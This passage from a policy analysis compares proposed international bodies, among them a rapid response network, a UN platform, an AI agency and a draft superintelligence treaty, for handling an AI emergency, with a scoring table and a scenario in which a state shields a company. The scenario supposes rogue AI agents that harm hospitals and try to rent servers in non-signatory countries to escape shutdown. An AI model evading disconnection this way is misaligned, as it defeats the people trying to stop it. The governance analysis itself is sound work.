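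Other critics worry that a government could raise a false alarm to cripple a foreign competitor, or use inspections to steal a model. Scher and colleagues cite the UN inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s as a precedent, but American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used those inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require the technical body to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and a French or Indian company could reasonably object to that.

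Wilkinson and colleagues propose that emergency powers should apply only under conditions defined in advance and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. An automatic end date would also help. These safeguards need not slow the response if the review comes after the order. A judge could examine a shutdown on the fifth day and award compensation if it was unjustified. The hardest mistakes to repair would be leaked secrets and harm to patients whose hospital lost a service it needed.

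A weak body might also do harm by making governments feel safer than they are. Ministers could point to the new network and put off the unpopular work of giving an official the power to disconnect servers. The WHO's experience makes this a serious concern, since before COVID-19 almost every country had promised to prepare for epidemics and many had not.

Supporters reply that strong institutions often start out weak. For decades, IAEA inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared. After they learned in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency drew up a stronger agreement, ready by 1997, that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept the agreement. The reply is fair, but the improvement came only after a failure and took six years. A better safeguard against false comfort would be unannounced drills, including at night, with published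 results, because ministers could hardly claim that the system worked if a third of the contact points did not answer.

### The five tests

The table applies the five tests to each proposal as its supporters describe it. The entry for the Emergency Platform is based on the 2023 version, before governments removed the platform from the Pact.

| Proposal | Legal authority | Binding force | Speed | Reach to companies and servers | Can one state block it? |
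|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response Network | Yes, once members sign | For sharing data and a minimum response | Data in 24 to 48 hours | Only through members' own laws | No, but state A could stay out |
| Truby's UN framework | Depends on its mandate | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Depends on who runs it |
| Emergency Platform | Only for very large shocks | No | Probably weeks | No | No |
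| International AI agency | Yes, for information and standards | No | Not settled | Weak without the United States and China | No, but state A could stay out |
| American-led forum | Not settled | Not settled | Could be fast for American companies | Strongest in the United States | Probably the United States |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Doubtful for ordinary agents | Yes, for its parties | Inspection in 24 hours, explanation in 5 days | Strong for large groups of AI chips | Yes, the United States or China |

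None of the proposed bodies passes every test. Those that no state can block have little or no power to give orders, which is probably why governments might tolerate them. The Rapid Response Network comes closest to being useful soon, because the institutes already exist and its members could agree on a minimum response without setting up a new organization.

### Variant 2

Suppose state A belongs to the Rapid Response Network but protects its company. Its institute would be required to share what it knew within two days, but its government could tell it not to. The other institutes could still combine the logs from the hospitals and the rented servers. If the members' minimum response included locking the listed accounts and disconnecting the listed machines, the host countries would have to do both, and state A could not veto this. However, the network could not make the company withdraw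 the model.

The Emergency Platform would let the Secretary-General convene the affected governments and cloud companies over state A's objections. Chesterman and Hall's agency could publish an assessment that smaller countries would trust more readily than an accusation by a rival power. Neither could compel state A to hand over the company's logs, so both would rely on whatever evidence the victims could supply.

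The result under the draft treaty depends on which country state A is. If it is the United States or China, it can veto the inspection and any finding against itself, which leaves the other parties with protective actions against a nuclear-armed state. Britain, France and Russia, however, would not initially sit on the treaty's Council. If state A were one of them and had joined the treaty, the United States and China could together order an inspection and expect access within a day. A veto in the UN Security Council could not block that order.

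An agreement limited to countries that host servers would not need state A. Each host would consent in advance to disconnect listed machines, and only a large majority of the members could cancel an alert. If all five hosts had signed and had suitable laws, they could probably cut off the rented servers within the 72 hours. The agents could then try to rent machines in countries that had not signed. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, so an agreement without it would leave many machines that the agents could try to rent.
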